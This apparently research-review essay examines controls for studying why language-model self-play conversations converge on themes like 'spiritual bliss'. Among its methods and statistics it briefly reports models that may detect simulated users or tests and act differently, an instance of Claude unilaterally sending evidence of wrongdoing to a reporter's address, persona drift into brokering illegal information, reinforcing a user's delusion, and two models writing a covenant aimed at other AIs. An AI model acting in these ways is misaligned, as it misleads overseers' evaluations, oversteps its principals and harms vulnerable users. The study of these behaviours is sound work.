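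The researchers wrote five user characters in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI. Each character had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per area, each up to 15 turns long. They repeated the experiment with three models in the user's role (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the result wouldn't depend on the habits of one simulated user. With all three, the models under test stayed close to their assistant character during coding and writing, and drifted far from it during therapy and philosophy.

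A description of a control that uses simulated users is incomplete unless it specifies what kind of users were simulated. An experimenter will find that the model stays stable with simulated programmers but drifts with simulated philosophers, so any average over the two depends on how many of each were included.

Lu and colleagues then found that the meaning of the latest user message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in the model's position in its next reply, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on the model's previous position. Requests for checklists or technical explanations kept the model in its assistant character, while emotional confessions and demands that it reflect on itself drew it away. In one conversation, a prompt had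 turned Qwen into a broker of illegal information. After several ordinary how-to questions, it drifted back toward the assistant character and refused a request for a fake passport in half of the attempts.

If this also applies to larger models, it helps to explain why conversations drift so far in self-play. A copy of the model that is already musing about the cosmos won't interrupt with a practical request, such as for a checklist, as a person eventually will. However, the researchers acknowledge a weakness in the regression, which is that each user message is itself a response to the conversation so far. If the model has already started to drift, the simulated user may respond with a stranger message, and the regression would then attribute to that message a change that had already begun.

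Some of the simulated users were also rather strange. One wrote, "tell me what the air tastes like when the tokens run out". People checked the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues say the conversations probably don't fully represent real ones, and they call for the same study with humans.

### Can the model tell that its user is a model?

A simulated user is meant to restore the normal situation, in which the model responds as if it is helping a person. This fails if the model recognizes its partner as another AI, however the messages are labeled. AI minds may then come up as a topic for the same reason as in self-play, or the model may treat the conversation as a test and behave unusually well. Recognition could therefore raise or lower the measured rate.

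Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* by showing a model a single response and asking it to choose, from a list, which family of models had written it. Models were best at identifying their own family. On math problems, for example, OpenAI's GPT models scored 0.37 out of 1 for recognizing one another and far lower for other families. Familiarity also helped, with accuracy at 33.8% when the other model had come out before the identifying model's training data ended and 14.9% when it had come out later.

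These scores are far from perfect, but models are best at identifying partners from their own model family, which complicates experiments that use one model on both sides of the conversation.

Choi and colleagues also found that telling a model which other model it is dealing with can change its behavior. When a model knew which model it was helping with math, its explanations became more useful, and the weaker partners' accuracy rose by up to 10%. Models that knew which model would judge their answers usually wrote answers that the judge preferred. Because the researchers revealed the identity in these tests, the results don't show that a model identifies its partner by itself during a conversation and then changes its behavior. The researchers also didn't ask a model to distinguish an AI from a human.

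Anthropic tested whether models can tell a real user from a simulated one in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had released only to selected partners. It took real sessions from its programming tool, had a model rewrite the human's messages from summaries, and asked the same model to tell the real version from the imitation. More capable models did better, and they were improving faster at spotting imitations than at writing them. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in the comparison, sometimes mistook typical human traits, such as typos and abrupt commands, for signs of AI writing. Mythos Preview used those traits effectively when imitating a person.

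The judge had to pick the fake from two versions shown side by side, which is much easier than noticing an artificial user unprompted. Still, the trend is a problem for this control. A simulated user that one generation of models cannot detect may be detected by the next, so a change in behavior between releases could come from better detection rather than a different tendency to converge.

In a joint interview with Fish, Bowman says that models in contrived scenarios sometimes act a little cartoonishly without ever voicing suspicion. One instance of Claude sent evidence of wrongdoing to an address that began with "investigative.reporter", although it was surely capable of better judgment. Checking transcripts for remarks such as "this seems like a test" will miss this behavior.

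Experimenters could measure the effect by varying the partner and the label separately. Some conversations would have a human partner and others a simulated one. The system prompt would describe the partner as a person in half of each group and as an AI in the other half. If the theme changes with the label, the model's belief about its partner matters. If it changes with the actual partner regardless of the label, the cause is more likely to be something in the messages, though that could include clues that reveal who wrote them.

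### Replaying someone else's messages

In experimental psychology, a yoked subject receives exactly the events that another subject's actions produced, but cannot influence them. In the conversational version, researchers record one side of a conversation and send those messages, in order, to a different model or a fresh instance. The messages remain realistic and varied, but the partner can't amplify the model's behavior because the messages don't depend on the model's replies.

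Lu and colleagues used such replays to test activation capping, a remedy for persona drift that stops the activations from moving too far from the assistant end of the axis. In one conversation, a user became convinced that Qwen was awakening and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unmodified model replied that the user was "touching the edges of something real". The researchers sent the same user messages to the capped model, which hedged and did not reinforce the delusion. Because both models received the same messages, the user can't have caused the difference.

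But the replay can't show how that conversation would have continued. A real user who had received a sober answer at turn three might have calmed down, argued or left, while the recorded user carries on as if the model had agreed.

The main confound is the growing mismatch between the recorded messages and the model's new replies. The messages fit well enough at first, but as the replies diverge from the original ones, the partner starts to thank the model for things it never wrote. Lu and colleagues found that replaying did not dramatically disrupt the flow in their case studies, where the user mostly pursued a topic of their own. It is likely to disrupt self-play more, since each message there builds on the last one's imagery. A confused model might also begin to comment on how odd the conversation is, which could lead it to discuss its own nature. The control would then cause some of the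 behavior it was meant to test for.

Experimenters can avoid the mismatch by generating only one new reply at each point of the recorded conversation and then returning to the original transcript. Every reply has a coherent history, but small changes can't build up across turns, so the method measures the model's next reply but can't show where a whole conversation would end up.

For spiritual bliss, the most useful replay would take one side of an Opus 4 conversation that ended in bliss and send it to models that don't normally end there. If their conversations also ended in bliss, the messages would be enough to produce that ending. A second replay would send Opus 4 the human side of a long chat about gardening. If the conversation still ended in cosmic unity, encouragement from another copy of the model would be very unlikely to be the cause.

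### Nothing but "hi"

The least responsive partner sends the same message every turn, such as the instruction to "continue". Anthropic tried a message with even less content by having the user send "hi" repeatedly.

In one-off tests, earlier Claude models reacted very differently. Claude Sonnet 3.5 got irritated, threatened to stop answering, and then replied only "[No response]". Opus 3 treated the greetings as a meditative ritual. Opus 4.6 made up musical parodies. Opus 4, whose self-play often ended in talk of cosmic unity, listed a fun fact about each number as the greetings added up. Its response fits the idea that the bliss state needs a partner that encourages it, but this was a single test of unstated length.

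Anthropic ran the test at scale only with Mythos Preview. For about seven turns, the model expressed puzzlement and remarked on the pattern. It then chose a way to entertain itself, often a serial story, and escalated it over 50 to 100 turns, with climaxes at round numbers. In one transcript, eleven animals from the land of Hi-topia set out to confront a villain called Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. In another, a candle went out at the hundredth "hi". The stories were often about loneliness or the wish to be heard. Eventually, the replies shrank to one or two emojis or "hi".

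When the same model talked with a copy of itself, half of the 200 conversations centered on uncertainty, especially about its own experience, and 55% ended with the two instances repeating themselves about their inability to stop. Anthropic gives no comparable percentages for the "hi" conversations, but they were clearly about different subjects.

The escalation also exposes a gap in the toy feedback model. There, a partner fixed at 0 held every reply at 0.1 forever. Mythos Preview kept building for dozens of turns although its partner added nothing, presumably because it was also reading its own earlier replies. The formula can include this by dividing the following into two parts:

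reply = b + p × (partner's last message) + s × (model's own last message)

With made-up values of b = 0.1, p = 0.4 and s = 0.5, two copies still settle at 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1.0. With a partner fixed at 0, the model settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. If the model follows its own text more closely and its partner less (s = 0.8, p = 0.1), two copies again settle at 1.0, but the model with the fixed partner settles at 0.5. A script therefore removes the partner's feedback but keeps the model's feedback on itself.

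The message "hi" isn't neutral either, because a greeting implies that somebody is there. Fifty greetings suggest somebody unusually devoted, which may explain the loneliness in the stories. The repetition also encourages counting, and the stories reach their climaxes at round numbers in the count. The shrinking replies at the end could also be imitation, since the partner's messages were only two letters long. Repeating the test with a full stop, a weather report or a randomly ordered list of dull questions would show which of these features depend on the greeting.

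## What do conversations between different models show?

A user who only writes "hi" can't amplify a theme, but the exchange is hardly a conversation. In mixed-play, the model converses with a different model instead of a copy of itself, and the other model can respond, change the subject or amplify a theme.

### What a change of partner can establish

Suppose model A drifts to cosmic unity in self-play and models B, C and D don't. The experimenter pairs A with each of them. If all three conversations end in cosmic unity, the tendency belongs to A and doesn't depend on talking to a copy. If only the conversation with B does, the theme depends on that pairing. If none do, either A needs a copy of itself to reach the theme or all three partners suppress it, and a scripted partner would help determine which.

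The experimenter has to score each model's turns separately. A transcript full of talk about cosmic unity could come from model A alone, while model B stays on another topic, or from both models, with B taking up the theme in response to A.

Each partner model also needs its own self-play baseline. In the self-play runs by Lopez-Sola and colleagues, four of seven models settled into spiritual bliss: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. If two of these four reached bliss while talking to each other, nobody could tell which one had caused it. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 would be more informative partners because they mostly stayed in earlier stages. The model must also matter, since these three had the same kind of dialogue and didn't settle into bliss, although Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that the attractor reflects the dynamics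 of dialogue and not the characteristics of a particular model.

A single conversation between different models can show that escalation doesn't require a model to talk to a copy of itself. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?* reproduces a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. Kimi began soberly, writing that it had no inner monologue and no felt sense of weighing options. Several turns later, it was comparing the two of them to cosmic tricksters who keep the universe mysterious to itself. However, the opening message had told Claude that it was meeting "another LLM" and that the person who set up the chat was curious what they would discuss. One transcript also can't show whether Claude led Kimi to escalate or Kimi would have done so with any partner.

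### Ko and Geiping's debates

Ko and Geiping tested mixed-play systematically, using debates instead of free conversation. They chose 20 topics, including tuition-free college, zoos, the death penalty and *Pokémon GO*. In the system prompt, they placed both participants in "a vibrant online discussion forum" and told one that it intrinsically believed the case for the proposal, and the other that it believed the case against. Each debate opened with a neutral message introducing the topic and ran for 20 turns.

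The mixed-play experiments used seven models, most of them small and cheap: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini Flash, Grok 4.1, Qwen 3.5 and Nvidia's Nemotron. The results table has 17 rows. Fifteen cover every pairing of the six models other than GPT-4.1 nano, one covers GPT-4.1 nano's only pairing, with GPT-4o mini, and one repeats the pairing of Grok and Qwen in reverse order.

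Even the assigned debates drifted. On a scale from −1 to 1, average agreement with the previous message rose from 0.28 in the first few turns to 0.69 in the last few. The share of rebuttals fell from about 16% to 6%. Ko and Geiping could afford to run Claude Opus 4.5 only in self-play and only for 10 turns, and its late messages included "Stillness shared" and "Here."

### Does each model have its own ending?

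To compare endings, Ko and Geiping used SBERT, a program that turns a message into a list of 384 numbers. These numbers are coordinates, and messages with similar meanings lie close together. They subtracted the average position for each topic so that debates about zoos and taxes could be compared more by manner than by subject. A model's endpoint is the position of its last message.

Ko and Geiping then calculated a basin separation score for each model. The score is the average squared distance between the model's self-play endpoints and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the model's own endpoints (their average squared distance from their center). Scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that a model's endpoints occupy their own region.

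This threshold is too easy to meet, because no model can score below 1. The average squared distance between two sets of points equals the squared distance between their centers plus the spread of each set, so dividing it by one set's spread gives at least 1. Two models with the same center and the same spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that, because the model nearest to them, Gemini Flash, has unusually tightly clustered endpoints.

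The same identity supports part of the conclusion. The average squared distance between Grok and Gemini Flash is about 0.484. Subtracting Grok's spread of 0.312 and Gemini's of 0.072 leaves 0.100 for the squared distance between their centers. If the two models had the same center, chance differences over 20 topics would produce only about 0.02. So the two models end in different places on average, but the difference is small compared with the variation in Grok's own endings.

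Ko and Geiping also report a better test, the silhouette score, which compares each endpoint's distance from its own group with its distance from the nearest other group. On a scale from −1 to 1, grouping by model scored 0.066 and grouping by topic scored −0.032. The score for models was far higher than random relabeling would produce. Ko and Geiping conclude that model identity shapes the endpoint more than the topic does. That seems right, although the regions overlap heavily at a score of 0.066. Runs with neutral roles or repeated seeds led to similar regions.

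### Measuring the pull of a partner

For each pair of models and each topic, self-play provides two reference points, model A's endpoint s(A) and model B's endpoint s(B). When the two models debate each other, A ends at m(A) and B at m(B). Ko and Geiping define four measures from these points.

Partnerward pull, written α, is the fraction of the way that a model has moved from its own self-play endpoint toward its partner's:

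α(A) = (m(A) − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

The dot stands for the dot product, which here equals the length of the line between the two self-play endpoints times the part of A's movement along that line. Dividing by the squared length gives that movement as a fraction of the line's length. A value of 0 means A has not moved in that direction, 1 means it has moved the full distance, and a negative value means it has moved away from B.

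Off-axis drift is A's movement at right angles to that line, divided by the line's length. Dominance of A over B is α(B) − α(A), so it is positive when B moves toward A more than A moves toward B. Pair contraction compares how far apart the models end in the two settings:

contraction = 1 − |m(A) − m(B)| / |s(A) − s(B)|

For example, suppose self-play takes A to (0, 0) and B to (4, 0), but after talking to each other, A ends at (1, 3) and B at (2, 0). A has moved one of the four units toward B, so α(A) = 0.25. B has moved two of the four toward A, so α(B) = 0.5, and A's dominance is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. A has also moved three units sideways, so its off-axis drift is 3/4 = 0.75, while B has none. The models end √(1² + 3²) = 3.16 units apart, compared with 4 in self-play, so the contraction is 1 − 3.16/4 = 0.21.

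In the actual debates, mean contraction was 23.6%. It reached 68.0% for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both OpenAI models, and was slightly negative for Grok and Gemini Flash. The confidence interval for contraction includes zero in four of the 17 rows. So models usually end closer together than their self-play endpoints are, but still some distance apart.

Average α ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano. Haiku also dominated all five of its partners, though its lead over Qwen was too small to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, Haiku keeps roughly three quarters of its usual ending whichever model it talks to, as expected if the tendency belongs to Haiku itself. The value for GPT-4.1 nano is harder to interpret because its only partner was GPT-4o mini. GPT-4.1 nano may be easy to move, or GPT-4o mini may be especially good at moving it.

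Off-axis drift was near 0.8 for every model, but this is weak evidence that mixed conversations end somewhere new rather than at a compromise between two self-play endings. In an appendix, Ko and Geiping replaced each model's mixed-play endpoint with its self-play endpoint from a different topic, which no partner could have influenced. The drift still averaged 0.752, compared with 0.817 in the real mixed debates. About nine tenths of the drift is therefore ordinary variation.

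### Pull without influence

The paper includes no such check on α or dominance, and both measures need one. The argument below is not in the paper, but it uses its definitions and published figures.

If partners had no influence, A would end in the same general area with B as it does with itself, and its runs would differ only by chance. Even then, α would average above zero, because the self-play endpoint enters the formula twice, as the start of A's movement and as one end of the line to B. Any single self-play run misses A's average ending by some chance amount. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every miss is sideways to the direction of B, so the line from that run's endpoint to B points slightly back toward A's average. A fresh run also tends to land nearer the average, and the formula counts this return as movement toward B.

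Let D be the distance between the two models' true average endings, and let σ² be the run-to-run variance, meaning the average squared distance of a run from its model's average. If both models have the same variance, the top of the formula averages σ² because the same miss appears in both factors. The bottom averages D² + 2σ² because both ends of the line are noisy. With no influence at all,

α ≈ σ² / (D² + 2σ²)

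If D = 4 and σ² = 4, this is 4/24, or about 0.17. The value rises toward 0.5 as the two models become more alike. Two models with identical average endings would each appear to move halfway toward the other, even if neither responded to the other.

Dominance has a related problem. A model can look like the leader merely because its endings vary less than the other model's. When neither model influences the other, the numerator of α(A) averages A's own variance, and the denominator averages D² plus both variances. If D is still 4, but A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 7, the false pull is 1/24 (0.04) on A and 7/24 (0.29) on B. A's dominance is then 0.25, the same as in the worked example.

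Bootstrap intervals don't solve this. Ko and Geiping resampled their topics 2,000 times to estimate how much the measures vary from topic to topic, but a bias that affects every topic will also affect every resample. Qwen is ahead by 0.23 and 0.26 in the two rows for Grok and Qwen, which is good evidence that the result is repeatable. But both rows probably use the same self-play endpoints, and if so, they share any bias from those endpoints.

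The published figures give a rough idea of how large the false pull could be. A model's endpoints spread out across topics partly by chance and partly because the topics differ. In the worst case, the spread is all chance, and the false pull toward the nearest rival would be the spread divided by the average squared distance to that rival, which is 1 divided by the separation score. The pull would be lower for partners farther away.

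| Model | Observed α | Rough ceiling on false α | Average dominance over partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 | 0.43 | +0.37 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | +0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 | 0.49 | −0.03 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 | 0.67 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 | 0.55 | −0.36 (one partner) |

(The dominance column averages the published pair scores. For the first six models it covers only their meetings with one another.)

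Gemini Flash moved more than twice as far as noise could account for, so its partners almost certainly caused some of that movement. GPT-4.1 nano also moved farther than noise could account for. For the other five models, noise could in principle account for all of the observed α. It probably accounts for only part, since topics surely cause some of the spread, but the published results are not enough to determine how much of α is left.

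Haiku's dominance is better supported than its α. Its endpoints are more spread out than Gemini Flash's and GPT-4o mini's. If that spread reflects run-to-run noise, the bias should have made those two models look dominant over Haiku, but Haiku led both by about half a unit. Nemotron and Grok have larger spreads than Haiku, so noise may have contributed to Haiku's lead over them.

Another of Ko and Geiping's checks can be read in two ways. When they averaged each model's endpoints over all topics before calculating anything, dominance changed sign in seven of the 17 rows, and mean contraction rose from 23.6% to 44.0%. They conclude that averaging first overstates contraction. But averaging 20 endpoints also removes most of the noise, and noise makes contraction look too small. For example, if the true distance falls from 4 to 2 and every endpoint has a variance of 4, a real contraction of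 50% is measured as 29% (1 − √(12/24)). The changed signs could come from noise, or from partners that influence each other differently on different topics.

Contraction is also biased upward, because the two mixed-play endpoints come from one conversation while the two self-play endpoints come from separate conversations. Two speakers who have just discussed emergency phone calls will both mention such calls, and this alone brings their last messages closer. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) dealt with a similar problem by comparing real exchanges with a randomly sampled control. Models still adapted significantly to the other side's style, often as much as people do or more. For the debates, a suitable control would compare A's last message in one conversation with B's last message in another conversation between the same two models on the same topic.

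A second, independent self-play run can correct α. The experimenter uses A's second self-play endpoint in place of the mixed-play endpoint and calculates α as before. A didn't interact with B in that run, so any α it produces is false and can be subtracted. In the two-dimensional example, a variance of 4 would give a false pull of 0.17 for both models. A's pull would shrink from 0.25 to 0.08 and B's from 0.5 to 0.33. The variances needn't be equal or even known, because each model's correction is calculated from its own self-play runs. One extra self-play debate per topic for each of the seven models would take 140 debates, and averaging several would make the correction more precise.

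### Habits that spread

Ko and Geiping also measured influence in a way that avoids this bias. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored every message for traits such as flattery, agreement and meta-commentary (comments on the conversation itself). To measure the transfer of a trait from model A to model B, they took B's average score when talking to A and subtracted B's average score in self-play. Because this is a simple difference between two averages, chance can raise or lower it but doesn't favor either direction.

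Haiku had the highest rate of meta-commentary in self-play, at 0.331, followed by Qwen at 0.116. Its partners' meta-commentary rose by about 0.15 on average. In a debate on banning cell phones from schools, Haiku asked whether it and Gemini had tested their consensus or were just reinforcing it. Gemini praised this as "a critical metacognitive insight" and soon began analyzing the conversation too. These results are stronger evidence than α that Haiku influences its partners, and they show that the influence consists of increased meta-commentary.

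Flattery spread most from Gemini Flash Lite, whose partners' scores rose by 0.12, followed by Qwen and GPT-4o mini. The paper illustrates this with a debate on school uniforms in which GPT-4o mini and Gemini end up only thanking each other. But the two models have almost the same overall flattery score, 0.516 and 0.518, so the example is better evidence that two models prone to flattery reinforce it in each other than that one passed it to the other. Haiku slightly reduced its partners' flattery, and a ranking of models by general influence would hide differences like this.

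Opinions and style followed different patterns. After every turn, the models filled in a questionnaire about the topic. Gemini, GPT and Qwen tended to move toward neutral from either side of the debate, and GPT sometimes became more supportive of a proposal it had been told to oppose. Grok kept an extreme position throughout. Instances of Grok on opposite sides ended up writing similarly while still disagreeing, so similar endpoints in the 384-dimensional space don't show that two models have reached the same view.

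### Separating speaker, partner and pair

Psychologists have long faced the same problem with people. If Sandy trusts Mark, Sandy may trust everyone, everyone may trust Mark, or Sandy may trust Mark in particular. The social relations model, which Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s, separates these possibilities (Kenny, 1998, *Social Relations Modeling Information*). The actor effect is how a person behaves on average across partners, the partner effect is what the person brings out in others, and the relationship effect is how a person behaves toward a specific partner after accounting for the person's actor effect and the partner's partner effect.

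The usual design is a round robin, in which everyone in a group interacts with everyone else and the researcher records both sides. It needs at least four participants and a graded score rather than a yes or no. For language models, the score could be a 0–100 rating of how strongly one side's messages express the spiritual theme.

The following scores are invented. Each row is the model whose messages are being scored, and each column is its partner.

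| | with K | with L | with M | with N | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | – | 50 | 50 | 70 | 56.7 |
| L | 50 | – | 50 | 30 | 43.3 |
| M | 40 | 20 | – | 30 | 30.0 |
| N | 40 | 20 | 30 | – | 30.0 |
| Column average | 43.3 | 30.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 40.0 |

The row averages aren't quite fair, because no model has itself as a partner. K never gets the benefit of talking to K, for example, and the other three do. With four participants, the corrected formula is

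speaker effect = 9/8 × row average + 3/8 × column average − 3/2 × overall average

For K, this gives a speaker effect of 63.75 + 16.25 − 60 = 20. Swapping the row and column averages gives K's partner effect, 48.75 + 21.25 − 60 = 10. So K scores 20 points higher on the theme than the average model and raises its partners' scores by 10. L has a speaker effect of 0 and a partner effect of −10, so it writes an average amount of the theme but lowers its partners' scores by 10.

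A pair effect is the part of a score that these numbers leave unexplained. N has a partner effect of 0, so K should score 40 + 20 + 0 = 60 when talking to N. It scores 70, and the extra 10 may come from K's behavior with N in particular or from chance. Kenny explains in *Mathematics of the SRM* that a single measurement mixes the pair effect with error, and only repeated measurements can separate them. If K's score with N stays near 70 over many conversations, the pair effect is real.

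The design can also isolate the effect of talking to a copy, which psychologists don't study because a person can't be paired with themselves. Based on K's speaker and partner effects, its self-play score should be 40 + 20 + 10 = 70. If K scores 95, the additional 25 points come from talking to a copy, or from chance if the experimenter ran too few conversations. The prediction of 70 already accounts for how K writes with other models and how it affects their writing. This comparison is more informative than subtracting K's mixed-play average from its self-play score, which would attribute K's ordinary effect on its partners to talking to a copy.

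Ko and Geiping's six-model round robin, with 20 topics as repeated measurements, nearly fits the design, but they didn't analyze it this way. Their tables report α only as an average for each model, which isn't enough to calculate separate speaker and partner effects. The dominance scores allow a cruder analysis, in which each model gets one score and the dominance in each pair is predicted as the difference between the two models' scores. The best-fitting scores account for about 84% of the variation in dominance (measured as squared distance from zero). The same fit to random numbers would account for about a third.

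Dominance therefore seems to depend mostly on the individual models and less on the particular pairing. But the bias from noise depends on how steady each model is, so it could also produce a ranking, and the 84% may not all reflect influence. The models' general scores predict the result least well for Grok and Gemini Flash. The scores put them nearly level, but Gemini led by 0.33, so this pair is a good candidate for a real pair effect.

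Having few partners also tends to exaggerate how much participants differ in general, because a person who happens to meet partners they find easy to trust looks like a generally trusting person. In Kenny's six-person example, the apparent variance of actor effects was 2.11 using groups of four, 1.89 using groups of five and 1.77 using all six. Kenny estimated that it would fall to 1.31 with unlimited partners. A study that pairs each language model with three others will tend to exaggerate the differences between models in the same way. The method also treats participants as a random sample from a population, and six commercial models chosen by researchers aren't one.

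*Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026), a study of how opinions spread among language models, measures how strongly each agent's neighbors align with its changes of belief. It then divides the variation in this alignment among the agent, the network and the statement under discussion. If the agent's share is near zero, the agents are interchangeable as sources of influence, and none is an opinion leader.

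### When a pair invents something

Pair effects can be easier to recognize than to measure. The MATS researchers also connected Grok to Claude Sonnet, expecting Grok to drive Claude insane, but the two got along. Sonnet asked Grok to describe a color nobody had ever seen, one that "vibrates at the frequency of mutual recognition", and Grok named it "synchroil". They wrote a five-clause covenant in honor of the color, performed a "rite of encoding", and wrote a message meant to pass the obligation on to any other AI that read it.

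Sonnet then objected that they were just iterating on their own outputs and that it might be better to stop. Grok agreed, but they went on to exchange a wave emoji and the words "Synchroil rests".

Like self-play, the pair's conversation had escalating language and a long fade into near silence, but the shared mythology in the middle was new. The self-play excerpts from the same experiments contain no synchroil and no covenant, so neither model's self-play would have led anyone to expect them.

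One conversation isn't enough to call this a pair effect. In another conversation, Grok and Sonnet might well invent a holiday or a musical scale, and two Sonnets might invent a color, so counting appearances of "synchroil" would be useless. Raters who didn't know which models were talking could instead count how often the models start a ritual of any kind. Even a high rate for Grok and Sonnet wouldn't establish a pair effect, because Sonnet might propose rituals to every partner and Grok might accept every proposal. Each model would have to talk to several others, and the pair would have to start more rituals together than their habits with those partners predict.

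## What do base models, training checkpoints and later releases show?

Changing a model's partner shows how much a conversation depends on the partner, but not how the model acquired its habits. To investigate that, an experimenter can change only the weights and keep the harness, the openings and the number of turns fixed. Two copies of a base model, trained only to predict text, or of any checkpoint saved during later training can replace the two copies of the finished model. If an ending first appears after a particular stage of training, that stage probably contributed to it. Experimenters without access to checkpoints can compare successive releases from one company, but those releases differ by much more than one stage of training.

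### Why a base model is an awkward control

If two copies of a base model also drifted to cosmic unity, assistant training could hardly be the main cause. But the usual harness relies on the labels "user" and "assistant", and a base model has never learned to play either role, so the experimenter has to write the dialogue as a script, with a speaker's name before each line. The base model continues the script. When it starts writing the other speaker's part, the harness cuts it off, inserts the right name and prompts for more text.

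Having a base model continue a script changes the setup as well as the weights. A script is a single text that looks the same whoever's turn it is, so the base model is writing a monologue in the form of a dialogue. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved very differently in monologues and in pairs, so the change in setup should be taken into account.

The speakers' names also affect what a base model writes. "AI 1" and "AI 2" suggest science fiction, in which machines that meet often discuss consciousness or the fate of humanity. "Interviewer" and "Guest" will probably produce an interview, and "Alice" and "Bob" may produce text like a cryptography textbook's. An experimenter would have to try several sets of names to see which themes persist. Recent base models were probably also trained on many chatbot conversations posted online, so they may imitate an assistant fairly well without any training as one.

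A better comparison gives the finished model the same script as the base model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the base model reaches a spiritual ending in 10% of scripts, while the finished model does so in 15% of scripts and 80% of its ordinary self-play conversations. Training has then added 5 points where the format is the same, and the other 65 points appear only in the chat format. Those 65 points may still come from training, since training gives the chat format its meaning, but the habit would then be specific to the assistant role.

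Base models also tend to repeat themselves word for word, and each repetition of a phrase makes the next more likely. Convergence includes both repetition and shared themes, but they need separate measures. The experimenter can measure repetition within one conversation by counting the messages that are identical to the message two turns earlier. Measuring shared themes requires comparing conversations. For example, five runs form ten pairs. If all five runs get stuck, one on a recipe, another on a software license and so on, every run is repetitive but none of the ten pairs shares a theme. If four runs end in meditation without repeating a sentence, six of the ten pairs share a theme.

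A base model that loops easily would therefore help explain why self-play gets stuck. It wouldn't explain why Claude got stuck on cosmic unity.

### OLMo at different points in its training

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the training data and intermediate weights of its OLMo models, so outsiders can obtain their training checkpoints, unlike those of Claude or GPT. The MATS researchers ran their usual 30-turn self-play experiment on OLMo models at several points in training. They used an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, and a "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning first. They removed this reasoning from the Think version's messages.

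OLMo's assistant training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example conversations. In preference training, it sees pairs of answers to the same request and learns to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training reinforces those that score well, such as a math solution that a program has checked and found correct.

At step 1,000 of fine-tuning, the conversations filled with bullet points about safety policy and then with postscripts that grew from "P.S." to "P.P.P.P.P.P.P.P.S." After that, both sides sent the same message back and forth. By step 6,000, the repeated units were whole paragraphs, and all five runs ended up repeating the same two messages exactly, in a loop.

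Preference training made the text much more varied. After fine-tuning, the Instruct version had produced only empty assistant phrases. After preference training, it wrote programming tutorials, plans for a festival and a fantasy story with a plot that advanced, in which glowing grass spreads through a village and makes people confess things.

The researchers found the richest conversations early in reinforcement learning, at steps 50 and 500, on subjects such as gene editing and the glow of the vampire squid. By step 2,300, four of the five runs had turned to what the researchers called "pure zen". One side wrote "(Just being. Together.)" and the other answered "(I listen. I wait. I am.)", each with a leaf emoji.

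The apparent progression from loops to variety to meditation combines results from the two versions of OLMo and rests on few runs. If the true rate of meditative endings at step 2,300 were 50%, at least four of five runs would still end that way about 19% of the time (6 chances in 32). A breakdown that seems to describe the final released model counts only two meditative runs out of five. The other three were flattering, substantive and about a cultural tradition. With so few runs, the drop from four to two could be a real decline or chance. The five runs also seem to have used five different openings once each. Checkpoints can be compared fairly because they all had the same openings, but one run per opening is too few to separate an opening's effect from chance at any single checkpoint.

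A reader of the study checked the repetition by compressing the transcript files and calculating how many times smaller each one became. Compression software replaces repeated passages with short references, so repetitive text shrinks more. The ratios below are for the 32-billion-parameter Think model, and some checkpoints have several files.

| Point in training | Files | Compression ratio |
|---|---|---|
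| Fine-tuning, step 1,000 | 4 | 17 to 54 |
| Fine-tuning, step 3,000 | 2 | 28 to 30 |
| Fine-tuning, step 6,000 | 3 | 23 to 40 |
| Fine-tuning, step 9,000 | 2 | 35 to 36 |
| Fine-tuning, step 10,790 | 2 | 21 to 30 |
| After preference training | 1 | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning, steps 100, 400 and 750 | 3 | 15 to 17 |
| Released model | 1 | 17 |

The file format probably inflates all of these ratios, so only the differences between them mean much. Twelve of the thirteen fine-tuning files compressed more than any later file, which is good evidence that preference training reduced repetition. The ratio also fell in an older model, OLMo 2, from 20 after fine-tuning to 17 after preference training and 15 on release.

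The evidence that step 6,000 was the low point is weaker. The four files from step 1,000 differ by a factor of three, which is more than the typical difference between fine-tuning checkpoints. Some of those files may come from trial runs with other settings, but with only one file per checkpoint, the shape of the curve would have depended heavily on which files were kept.

The ratios also barely change during reinforcement learning. A program that measures repetition would not detect a conversation turning to meditation, so the evidence for that turn comes from people reading a few transcripts.

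### Does long self-play turn an assistant back into a base model?

The MATS researchers ran OLMo partly to test one explanation for the endings. Assistant training mostly consists of conversations in which somebody wants something, but self-play soon produces very different text, such as the tenth goodbye in a row. On such unfamiliar text, the habits from assistant training may weaken, and the model may go back to what it learned first, which was to continue whatever pattern it is given.

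The OLMo runs offer some support. The checkpoints closest to the base model got stuck fastest and repeated themselves most. One of the researchers said that these early checkpoints looked a lot like the base model, and that the endings became more coherent as training went on. But the published checkpoints begin at step 1,000 of fine-tuning, and without runs of the base model itself, the resemblance is only the researcher's impression.

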